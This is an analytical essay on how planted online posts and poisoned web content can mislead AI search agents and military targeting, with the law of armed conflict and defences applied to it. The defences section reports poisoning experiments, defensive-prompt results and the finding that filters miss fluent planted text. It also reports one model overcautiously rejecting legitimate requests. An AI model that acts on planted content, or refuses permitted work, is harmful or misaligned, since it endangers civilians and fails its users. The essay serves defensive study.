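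Falsely accusing someone of staging is also much easier than provoking a strike. A provoker has to deceive an army and wait for a strike that may never come, while an official only has to claim after a strike that it was staged. Suppose one in every 100 deadly strikes on civilians was provoked. If officials blame staging for that strike and for 20 of the other 99, only one of their 21 accusations, or about 5 percent, is true.

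These numbers are invented, but they show why an accusation of staging needs its own evidence, such as proof of who planted the false sign and proof that it appeared before the strike. Evidence that an enemy has staged scenes elsewhere is not enough, nor is one fake picture among many real ones. If a provocation did happen, any legal responsibility the provoker bears does not lessen the harm to the people killed.

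## What the law of armed conflict requires of the deceiver and the deceived

An army deceived by a planted report still has to justify its strike. Most of the rules it must follow are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. All three must still follow any of its rules that are also customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as binding.

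### What an attacker must check

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), the people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers this duty likely to be customary law as well, in both civil wars and wars between states. Many governments take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The duty therefore requires less checking from a platoon under fire than from a headquarters planning to bomb a building next week.

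Wolf argues that verification is required at every stage of AI-assisted targeting. Long before a strike, someone decides which kinds of people or places are lawful targets and which features the software will use to recognise them. If the designers let public posts about fighters count towards a military label, the officer who sees the result may have no way of knowing that they did. Wolf considers human oversight essential but thinks some precautions must be taken elsewhere in the system.

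Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether a place normally used by civilians is contributing to military action must presume that it isn't. The Pentagon's legal manual long rejected this presumption, but under a 2023 revision commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither text sets the required level of certainty as a percentage.

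The presumption only favors holding fire, which helps with a problem raised by Minab. The school's website and a planted post about fighters would both contradict an old official record, but only the website is a reason to hold fire. Even an unreliable source can raise enough doubt for that, but it shouldn't be enough to remove doubt. An enemy could exploit this by falsely claiming that a real command post houses patients, though the attacker would then lose a target instead of killing civilians.

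Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack, even after ordering it, if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. Three missiles hit the Minab compound in quick succession, and Just Security argues that investigators must establish whether anyone reassessed the target after the first.

Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which binds every state by treaty, gives hospitals a further safeguard. Before a misused hospital loses its protection, the attacker must give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and wait to see whether the other side heeds it. Hospitals are allowed to store small arms taken from wounded soldiers, so a genuine photograph of rifles in a hospital cupboard may not be evidence of misuse.

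### Honest mistakes

In the autumn of 1944, General Lothar Rendulic had his retreating German troops lay waste to Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he mistakenly thought Soviet forces were close behind. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because the situation as he saw it could honestly have led him to believe the destruction was necessary.

Later courts have required an attacker's belief to be reasonable as well as honest. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It held that soldiers may not attack a normally civilian object when, given the information they have, it is unreasonable to believe the object is contributing to military action.

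Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake makes a strike lawful. On one view, a strike aimed at a school breaks the law even if the attackers believed the school was a military target, although that belief may spare them punishment. The United States holds that attackers meet their legal duty if they believe, reasonably and in good faith, that the target is military. Just Security, which sets out both positions, adds that a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful.

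The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how each person's blame can shrink when many people contribute to an attack. In 2000, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that she should not pursue the aircrew, who had been given the wrong target, or senior leaders, who had received wrong information from another agency. The United States still agreed to pay China $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

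No published court ruling seems to decide whether an army may reasonably rely on public sources that it knows an enemy can manipulate. A starting point is Kwik's (2024) argument, in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, that the owner of an AI system is responsible for guarding against interference only if the interference is foreseeable and identifiable. Planted posts are clearly foreseeable by now, given the published experiments. Whether staff can identify a particular one depends on how much time and access they have.

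It seems reasonable to treat a public post as a reason to look at a building, but unreasonable to label the building as military based on the post alone when other checks were possible. Cases between these are harder, such as a post that appears to match ambiguous drone footage. A commander might also act reasonably on a summary that cites "several sources" if nobody had explained that these were anonymous posts. The fault would then lie mostly with whoever built or approved the tool that produced the summary, and they are much harder to connect to a particular death.

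### The legal argument over Minab

Nobody is known to have deceived the Americans who struck the school in Minab, but the strike has become the main test of how lawyers treat a civilian site wrongly labelled as a military target. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, writes that the strike appears to have breached Articles 51(2) and 52(1) of Additional Protocol I, which forbid attacks on civilians and civilian objects. In his opinion, both rules bind the United States, Israel and Iran even though none of them has joined the protocol. Amnesty International UK sees a failure to take feasible precautions. Just Security counts the failure to verify the target as a separate violation, because unclassified satellite pictures showed that the site had been converted to a school.

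There is much more disagreement about whether the strike was also a war crime. The UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was, and in September 2026 classed it as the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, says the finding rests on a reckless failure to verify the target. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door.

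The finding is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information, and the White House and the State Department rejected the report.

*The Iranian School Strike* (Opinio Juris, 2026) explains that the legal term "indiscriminate" includes attacks that are not directed at a known military objective. The term can therefore apply even to a missile that hit the building it was aimed at. The mission seems to reason that people who never checked what the building was could not properly direct an attack at a military objective. An obvious reply is that they aimed at one specific building, which they believed was military.

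Even lawyers who condemn the war have found the report weak. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) calls the American and Israeli attack on Iran an act of aggression but the mission's war crimes analysis unconvincing. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case.

Much of the dispute is about what the attackers had to know. Just Security applies the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which generally requires intent and knowledge. By that standard, an error from a stale database falls well short of a war crime. The United States has also not joined the court. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge, because it requires only negligence.

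Other sources allow for a lower threshold of fault. The Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Education under attack during conflict* (2026) says the strike would be a war crime if intentional, but notes that recklessness has also been considered an appropriate standard. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* takes a middle position, arguing that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness.

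The choice between a recklessness standard and an intent standard would matter a great deal in a poisoning case. Suppose an officer knows that an enemy is flooding a feed with fakes and approves a strike based on it anyway. If recklessness is enough for a conviction, this officer is at much greater risk than a colleague who never heard about the fakes. If prosecutors must prove intent to hit civilians, both will probably avoid conviction. A recklessness standard could tempt staff not to ask where information came from, although the separate duty to verify makes ignorance a poor defence.

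Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is unsuited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants straight after an attack. The Minab attack supports his argument, because much of the legal assessment depends on what particular people knew that morning, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

### Which deceptions are lawful

Article 37(2) of Additional Protocol I permits armies to deceive each other with ruses of war, and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. An army can fill an empty field with inflatable tanks to draw enemy bombs. Ruses are lawful only if they break no other rule.

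Article 37(1) defines perfidy as killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting them to believe that the law protects someone, and then betraying that trust. The standard example is a soldier who dresses as a civilian to get close enough to shoot. A false report that fighters are using a clinic does the reverse by persuading the enemy that the clinic has lost its protection, so it is hard to call the report perfidy, however vicious it is.

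The rules on protective emblems are also a poor fit. Article 38 forbids improper use of signs such as the red cross. It would cover a forged notice bearing the emblem and announcing that a hospital had closed, but not an ordinary anonymous post.

Article 51(7) bans using civilians to shield military sites or operations from attack. Someone trying to provoke a strike wants the attack to happen, so this rule fits badly too, unless the provoker also has fighters to protect.

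Artificial intelligence complicates all three rules. Kwik imagines an army that makes an enemy's system classify the army's own soldiers as Red Cross staff. He doubts that this is perfidy if the system acts alone, because in his view only a person can be deceived. The case for perfidy is stronger if a human operator calls off a strike because of the false label. He is also inclined to think that making software detect dozens of civilians who aren't there is not human shielding, because it puts no real civilian in danger.

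Some broader duties fit a planted report better. Article 48 requires parties to distinguish civilians from fighters at all times, and Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians in every military operation, not only in attacks. The duty to respect and protect medical units also applies outside attacks, so falsely reporting a clinic as a base plausibly breaches it even if no strike follows, though courts have not tested this.

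In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that states must not encourage people engaged in a conflict to violate the basic rules of the Geneva Conventions. It found that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by producing a manual for Nicaraguan rebels. The court's principle might cover a government that posted calls to bomb a hospital. A government that only lied about what was inside would have a better defence, because it would be presenting the strike as lawful.

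The Red Cross focuses on the harm that information causes. In 2023 an advisory board set up by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) included the spread of harmful information among the main digital threats to civilians in war. A year later, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, where states vote alongside the movement's own organizations, adopted a resolution on protecting civilians from the effects of digital activities during armed conflict. The resolution doesn't bind states as a treaty would. But focusing on harm has a practical advantage, because a hospital can show that a false rumour kept patients away without having to prove who started it.

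### When fooling a machine is an attack

The strictest duties, including the ban on excessive civilian harm, apply only to "attacks", so they don't bind a deceiver whose act doesn't count as one. In 2017, researchers at MIT 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern that led Google's image classifier to label it a rifle, with about 90 percent confidence, from many angles. Kwik asks how the law should treat an army's use of such a pattern in war.

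He develops the example in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). An army called Alpha occupies a town and guards it with AI-controlled guns. Its enemy, Beta, has turtle figurines handed out at the market, and the guns shoot dozens of villagers on their way home. Alpha's guns fired every shot, but Beta chose who would die. Kwik's reasoning can be set out in five premises:

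1. An act can be an attack because of its effects. Article 49(1) defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and lawyers increasingly accept that harmless-looking computer code qualifies if it causes death, injury or damage.
2. The violence must be intended or foreseeable. Otherwise people would be responsible for attacks they could not have anticipated.
3. A pattern or a tampered dataset can steer an enemy's system without giving anyone full control of it.
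4. Responsibility should follow deliberate steering. The Oslo Manual, written by a group of experts in 2020, already takes this view of hackers who pick a weapon's targets or intend it to hit civilians.
5. The system's owner often cannot detect the interference in time. If the interfering side has no duties either, nobody is responsible for protecting the civilians.

Kwik concludes that Beta attacked the villagers by handing out the turtles. With the fifth premise, he goes further than the Oslo Manual, under which the system's owner keeps the attacker's duties if the interfering side merely foresees indiscriminate fire. Kwik would place those duties on the interfering side in that case too.

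| What the interfering side wants | Is it an attack, according to Kwik? |
|---|---|
| The enemy's system to fire on the enemy's own forces | Yes |
| The system to fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| The system to waste its fire, no matter on what | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| The system to overlook soldiers | Usually not |
| The system to become less accurate in general | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

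A British deception in the Second World War belongs in the third row. Kwik describes how false intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake, although the British were presumably trying to draw the bombs away from their real targets. By his test, the deception could have been an attack by Britain on its own people. Boothby would probably disagree, since according to Kwik he calls this kind of redirection a "parry" and thinks that a side which doesn't choose the new target does not take on an attacker's duties.

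The argument is weaker for planted posts than for the turtle that looks like a rifle to a machine. Nobody can see what misleads the machine, but anyone can read a false post and ask who wrote it, so the fifth premise is much weaker here. This matters more when the deceiver only foresees civilian deaths than when the deceiver wants them, because in the second case Kwik's conclusion rests on the deceiver's purpose.

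Kwik notes that an AI summary only influences an officer, who then decides whether to strike. Kwik therefore asks whether it was reasonable for the officer to believe the advice and how far the deceiver could foresee that the officer would believe it. Criminal law partly answers this through Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, under which a person can commit a crime through someone else, even someone innocent. But prosecutors would have to show that the deceiver had real control over the result, which is difficult when several reviewers could have stopped the strike.

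Defining an attack by its purpose also has the strange consequence that a post nobody read could be an attack on a clinic where nothing happened. Kwik notes that a failed attack is still an attack if its author directly intended violence.

Article 49(1) of the treaty covers violence "against the adversary", but someone provoking a strike may well choose a clinic on their own side of the front. On a narrow reading, that person has not attacked an adversary. Kwik's turtle story avoids this problem because the town is under enemy occupation, which Article 49(2) expressly covers. Someone who provokes a strike that kills people on their own side could still face murder charges under domestic law.

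Under Article 51(8), any violations by the deceiver do not release the deceived side from its duties towards civilians. Alpha would still have to monitor its guns and stop using them once something was obviously wrong.

### A clinic and twenty minutes

Suppose one person writes five posts claiming that fighters have moved into a maternity clinic. An AI agent reports that "multiple local sources" place fighters there, and a commander has an aircraft overhead with fuel for twenty more minutes.

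The commander knows that the building is a clinic, so the presumption of civilian use applies. Five posts from a single author would raise a 1 percent chance of military use to about 4 percent at most, by the arithmetic used earlier for a hypothetical hospital. The commander can't know that there is only one author, but can ask who the sources are, which is feasible because it takes a minute.

The twenty-minute limit is a weaker excuse for skipping checks than it seems, because it comes from the aircraft's fuel supply and the clinic will still be there tomorrow. If feasible checks would take an hour, the commander should normally let the aircraft return to base.

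Suppose the posts are true and fighters are inside the clinic. They may be patients, in which case the clinic keeps its protection. If they are using it as a base, the commander still has to give a warning, and nobody can safely move women in labour and newborn babies within twenty minutes. The posts alone therefore cannot justify a strike before the fuel runs out. The main exception is self-defence in an emergency. The Pentagon's manual accepts that troops taking heavy fire from a hospital may shoot back, but those troops would have better evidence than a post.

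This protection disappears if the commander doesn't know that the building is a clinic. Suppose someone accepted the same posts a month ago and changed the building's entry in the file to "logistics site 14". The commander gives no warning and may have made a reasonable mistake. The lawyers would then have to examine whoever changed the label and how the army allowed its own record to be overruled on the basis of five anonymous posts.

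If the aircraft's camera then shows ambulances and women with infants, the crew must suspend the attack, whatever the file says.

For the deceiver, purpose matters most. If the deceiver worked for a party to the war and wanted the clinic bombed, the posts were an unlawful attack on civilians under Kwik's test, subject to the objection about whose civilians they were. If the deceiver only wanted to draw the aircraft away from an ammunition depot, the test depends on whether harm was foreseeable. Posts naming an empty field would have been an ordinary ruse, but these named a working clinic, so it is hard to deny that harm was foreseeable.

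The author and the commander could both be guilty, since the author's guilt does not reduce the commander's. Proving this would take evidence from both sides of the front. The author's messages might show why the clinic was chosen, and the target file would show what the commander had been told.

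## Defences and what they cost

The simplest way to keep a planted post out of an AI agent's report is to block the websites where strangers can post. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech examined three kinds of filter, and only blocking would reliably have stopped their own attack.

### Filtering what an agent reads and writes

Researchers blocked eight platforms, including Reddit, Facebook and Wikipedia, in Co-STORM, one of their agents, and reran all 176 questions. The agent did not search more to compensate. It found about 10 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 13 citations instead of 15. A language model graded the reports on a five-point scale for qualities such as coverage and depth, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26.

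Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that blocking degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 points is weak evidence of that. They think the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, so the grades may not fall when a report loses something that only a forum user knew. The loss could be much greater in a town under attack, where a doctor's Facebook post may be the only account of who is inside a clinic.

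A blocklist also misses any site not on it. The eight platforms did not include X or Telegram, where many false wartime claims have circulated. An adversary can set up new websites, as the operators of the Pravda network did about 150 times.

A finer filter would assess each passage separately. One common method measures perplexity, which is how unlikely the text is according to a language model. This works against attacks that use garbled strings of words, but the planted text at Cornell Tech was smoother than the real posts, so the filter would have removed real people's posts and kept the planted ones.

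Reversing the filter would not help much. Given one planted and one real snippet, the best of three such measures would pick out the planted one 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A reversed filter would also penalise witnesses who write well, and an adversary could evade it by writing in a different style.

A language model could screen the passages instead. Zhang and colleagues estimated that screening only user-written pages would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls, and that screening every page would add 33 to 61 percent. They did not test how many planted passages the screening would catch. A plain sentence saying that fighters moved into a clinic last week may contain nothing for a screening model to flag, even if it is false.

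The last filter checks the finished report. The researchers compared each poisoned report with a clean one on the same question, and the two were more alike than clean reports on the same topic usually were. The comparison slightly understates what the filter could detect, because the clean reports answered differently worded questions. But the planted name changed only a sentence or two, and one sentence about fighters would be enough to change how an officer sees a clinic.

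Asking a model to check its own work does not seem to solve this. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers about consumer technology on a scale from 0 to 1. After successful attacks, the models rated their answers 0.61 on average. A separate model that saw only the question and the answer gave an average of 0.30 after successful attacks and 0.75 after failed ones. A separate model therefore looks useful for spotting overpraised products, but a false report about a clinic may contain no such exaggeration.

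### Telling the model to be careful

Chen and colleagues also tested two defences on three of the models in SearchGEO, their experiment with planted product recommendations. The first was a defensive prompt that ranked types of evidence in five tiers, warned that any web page might be hostile, and told the model to find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The second was OpenClaw, a ready-made framework for running AI agents, with nearly all its default settings. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

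| Model | No defence | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models, but not against every attack. Requiring two or three independent sources gives little protection when an attacker has planted that many pages. On Gemini, planted pages that cited one another succeeded in 29 of 44 cases without the prompt and 30 with it.

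The OpenClaw framework made Gemini easier to fool with a single page posing as an authority, raising the attack's success rate from 27 to 59 percent. The researchers did not establish which part of the framework was responsible. They also had to tell the agents to search. Without that instruction, the MiniMax agent searched in only 0.3 percent of cases, and its failure to search would have looked like resistance to the attacks.

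These results mean an army has to test a defence on the exact model and software it uses, and test it again when either changes, as the models in Maven did in 2026.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted every attack, was also the model that wrongly rejected a real program or its add-ons in most of the clean tests. The stakes seem to have mattered, because these false rejections stopped when the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the agent only read information, such as flight prices, instead of acting on it. Claude still withheld a useful answer 75 percent of the time.

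Whether to bomb a building is among the highest-stakes decisions, so the same caution could lead a model to ignore a true post saying that a former barracks is now a shelter.

### Tracing claims and weighing sources

Chen and colleagues argue that instructions to the model can only supplement software that tracks where claims come from, checks whether sources are independent and verifies chains of citations, but they did not build such software. A basic version would record the page each sentence in a report relies on, follow that page's links and quotations back to the earliest version of the claim, and count these origins instead of pages.

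If a review and a forum post both relied on the same fake authority, the software would count them as one source. This should weaken the citation chain, SearchGEO's most successful attack. But three pages that never mentioned each other would still count as three sources, unless the software detected that one person had written them. Methods for detecting coordinated accounts are slow and can flag real witnesses.

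Tracing sources also takes more work than planting false information, because the attacker needs only a few easily made pages, while the defender has to check the sources for every question. Some traces will fail because an allied intelligence service refuses to reveal its source. Even so, investigators could examine the records after a mistaken strike.

In 2024 Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein found that models choosing between conflicting web pages relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question, while features that people value, such as scientific references, had little effect. The same year, Ruotong Pan and colleagues trained models to weigh documents using attached credibility labels, which made the models more resistant to misleading documents.

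Someone still has to assign the reliability labels. An account that has posted accurately for a year might earn a high rating, so a patient adversary could build up a good record before posting a false claim. Labelling each claim would be safer than labelling each account, but it would require checking every claim, which the labels were meant to avoid.

Another method, from Chong Xiang and colleagues in 2024, uses a model to answer the question from each document separately and then combines the answers. This limits the influence of one or two bad documents among many good ones. It offers little protection in a data void, where the planted page may be the only document.

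### Reports from people with verified identities

Ukraine's eVorog service checks who is sending a report before accepting it. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ministry of Digital Transformation launches eVorog chatbot in Telegram* (2022), users confirm their identity through Diia, the state's app for digital documents, and choose whether they saw equipment or soldiers. They then send a photo or video and mark the location.

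Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister responsible, said in March 2025 that the Diia login reduced the risk of Russian fakes, according to Rubryka's *‘YeVoroh’ chatbot proves effective as Ukrainians report hundreds of hostile activities weekly* (2025). He said Ukrainians had sent more than 660,000 messages in three years, but did not say how many were false. The news agency UNN later reported 674,000 users rather than messages, so the scale of the service is a little unclear.

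The login makes it hard for one operator to pose as 50 witnesses, and it links any lie to a name. In an earlier example, a 30 percent chance that an adversary had written a post cut its likelihood ratio from 4 to about 1.6. If identity checks reduced that chance to 5 percent, the ratio would be about 3. One report would then raise the estimated probability of military use from 1 percent to about 3 percent, which is still far too low to justify a strike.

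A person with a verified identity can still be wrong, repeat a rumour or lie under threat. Many of the reports come from occupied territory, where a soldier could force someone to send one. Verifying identity also puts honest users at risk, because evidence on their phones might connect them to a report about enemy troops.

Adversaries can attack the reporting channel too. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, has warned of fake copies of another official chatbot, used for reporting Russian attempts to recruit Ukrainians. People who use a fake might give their information to the Russian service they were trying to report.

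The SSU also ran a separate chatbot for reporting enemy movements. Ilya Vitiuk, its cyber security chief, said it received over 100,000 reports, which the SSU compared with drone, satellite and other intelligence before passing them to artillery units. This cross-checking probably protects better than a login does, at least for convoys, which a drone can see. A login also requires a national identity app and a population willing to help, so the United States could hardly have relied on one in Minab.

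### Evidence that can stop a strike but not justify one

An army could go further and adopt a rule that public material can be grounds for halting a strike or clearing a site, but never the only grounds for marking a site as military.

The argument for the rule is that an army may kill patients if it wrongly believes a post about fighters, which is worse than losing time or a target because it wrongly believed a post about patients. The rule also fits the legal presumption of civilian use. It would discourage anyone hoping to provoke a strike, since posts alone could no longer cause one.

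The words "by itself" need a strict definition, or a planted post could still decide the label when the other evidence is weak. One test would be to remove all public material from the target file and check whether the rest still justifies the label. This only works if the file records where each claim came from. Without that record, a post that someone accepted last month may now look like an official database entry.

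A planted post could also affect how analysts interpret better evidence, such as video footage, as the expectation of a bomber did in Kabul in 2021. A second analyst who has not seen the post could review the footage, but this takes time and another trained person.

The main objection is that an enemy could fake civilian activity to shield real forces. Inventing a few posts about patients would take much less effort than moving a command post. If the trick worked, the enemy would use it widely, and commanders would soon stop believing true posts about patients too.

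Suppose an army proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are civilian. Genuine public material identifies 15 of those 20, and the enemy fakes civilian activity at 100 of the 980 military sites, so the rule halts 115 strikes. If fresh surveillance exposes 90 of the fakes and the army gives up on the other ten sites, the rule has spared 15 civilian sites, delayed 90 strikes on military sites and prevented ten. If the enemy faked activity at all 980 military sites, the army would probably run out of drones to check them and abandon the rule.

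The army could limit this damage by letting a new post pause a strike for only a few hours, while a drone looks for antennas, guards or military vehicles. Ruling out a strike for longer would require evidence that is harder to fake, such as a long public record like the Minab school's.

A delay does little harm when the target is a warehouse, but people can die if a missile launcher fires in the meantime. The army's own sensors may show the launcher clearly enough, though, that a post about patients raises no real doubt. Command posts in ordinary buildings are the hardest cases, because the army may never learn from surveillance who is in the basement.

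An army that followed the rule would sometimes spare a real command post, and its own soldiers might die as a result. That is a serious risk, but the law already requires attackers to accept some of it by holding fire when they are in doubt. The rule seems worth adopting for places such as clinics and schools, where the law presumes civilian use, but much harder to defend for an isolated bunker.

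### No-strike lists, notification and emblems

Hospitals and aid groups can use humanitarian notification to tell armed forces where their buildings are and which routes their convoys will take, without waiting for an army to find their websites. Military staff can then add this information to a no-strike list or a flight plan.

This information often fails to reach the people who need it. American forces had the coordinates of the Kunduz hospital when they attacked it, and a similar failure led to the attack on World Central Kitchen's cars. In Yemen, the Saudi-led coalition bombed a hospital in Abs in August 2016, killing 19 people, although Médecins Sans Frontières said it had repeatedly shared the hospital's coordinates.

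Software could help with the first two failures by loading the list automatically and never proposing any site on it as a target. An adversary would then try to get a clinic taken off the list, and an obvious way is to plant a false report of fighters inside. Removing a site should therefore require more evidence than adding one, as well as approval from a named officer.

An enemy might also register a command post as a clinic, but a registration is harder to fake than an anonymous social-media post because staff can check it by calling an organisation they already know. Registration protects people only from armies that want to avoid hitting them, and in Syria the attackers often did not.

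Protective emblems, such as the red cross and red crescent, work without any database. In 2018 Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed that AI in weapons should recognise protected symbols and not attack whatever carries them. But a camera has to be able to see the symbol, even in the dark. The technical annex to Additional Protocol I recommends painting the red part of an emblem over black primer so that infrared instruments can identify it.

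Someone could paint a red cross on an ammunition store, although the law forbids it. A missing emblem is also poor evidence of military use, because some hospitals fear that a visible one will attract attacks. Emblem recognition should therefore follow the asymmetric rule as well, so that a red cross prompts an attacker to stop and look again, but its absence is not treated as a reason to fire.

### Testing with planted falsehoods

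An army can find out which of these defences work by planting falsehoods in a copy of its own system. Palmieri and colleagues found no such tests in their survey. They also describe how misleading an easy test can be. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91 percent on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, compared with 72 percent for human experts. But on another benchmark that copied the work of threat analysts, no model described complex attackers well enough to satisfy an analyst.

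A realistic test would follow an invented post about a clinic from the feed through the agent's report, the summary, the database entry and target vetting, and record where a person or an automated check stopped it. It should also include true posts that look suspicious, because otherwise a system could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Reviewers need testing as much as software does. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners alert. Exercises could test targeting staff in a similar way with planted fakes, which must never reach the live database.

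A system that stops all 300 planted falsehoods in a test could still have a true failure rate of about 1 percent, because a system with that rate would pass the test about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an adversary who planted 1,000 falsehoods could expect about ten to succeed. Real adversaries also change their methods after a failure, so the test result will become outdated.

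### The people who do the checking

Most of these defences end with a person who phones a hospital, questions a label or asks for another drone flight. In 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to put more such people in its commands. The plan called for real-time mapping of civilians' locations before an attack, according to Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026).

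The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the plan in DoD OIG (2026). By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives. That month, senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. None of the objectives was complete by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. Hegseth had announced no decision on the changes by April 2026, but commands had already lost or reassigned many of the staff, and the steering committee had stopped meeting. The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires.

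The department also stopped funding a database of civilian harm that was due to come into use in October 2025. In May 2026 the commander of the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) points out that the database could have helped.

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. It also developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 percent in an Army exercise, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). A defence official said a second tool, built with Maven, gave civilians a "better layer of protection".

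The article gives no accuracy figures for either tool. Faster assessments could free the remaining staff to make more phone calls. But if the assistant relied on poisoned public material, it would produce false assessments just as quickly, with fewer people left to question them.

Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the civilian-protection programme, and that civilian deaths since the cuts may lead to its partial restoration. In September 2026 a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters. The United States had helped found the effort but sent no delegation, according to Allam and Rose (2026) in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

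New money would not bring the expertise back quickly. The inspector general found that 15 parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people for the programme, and some of the specialists they did hire have since left.
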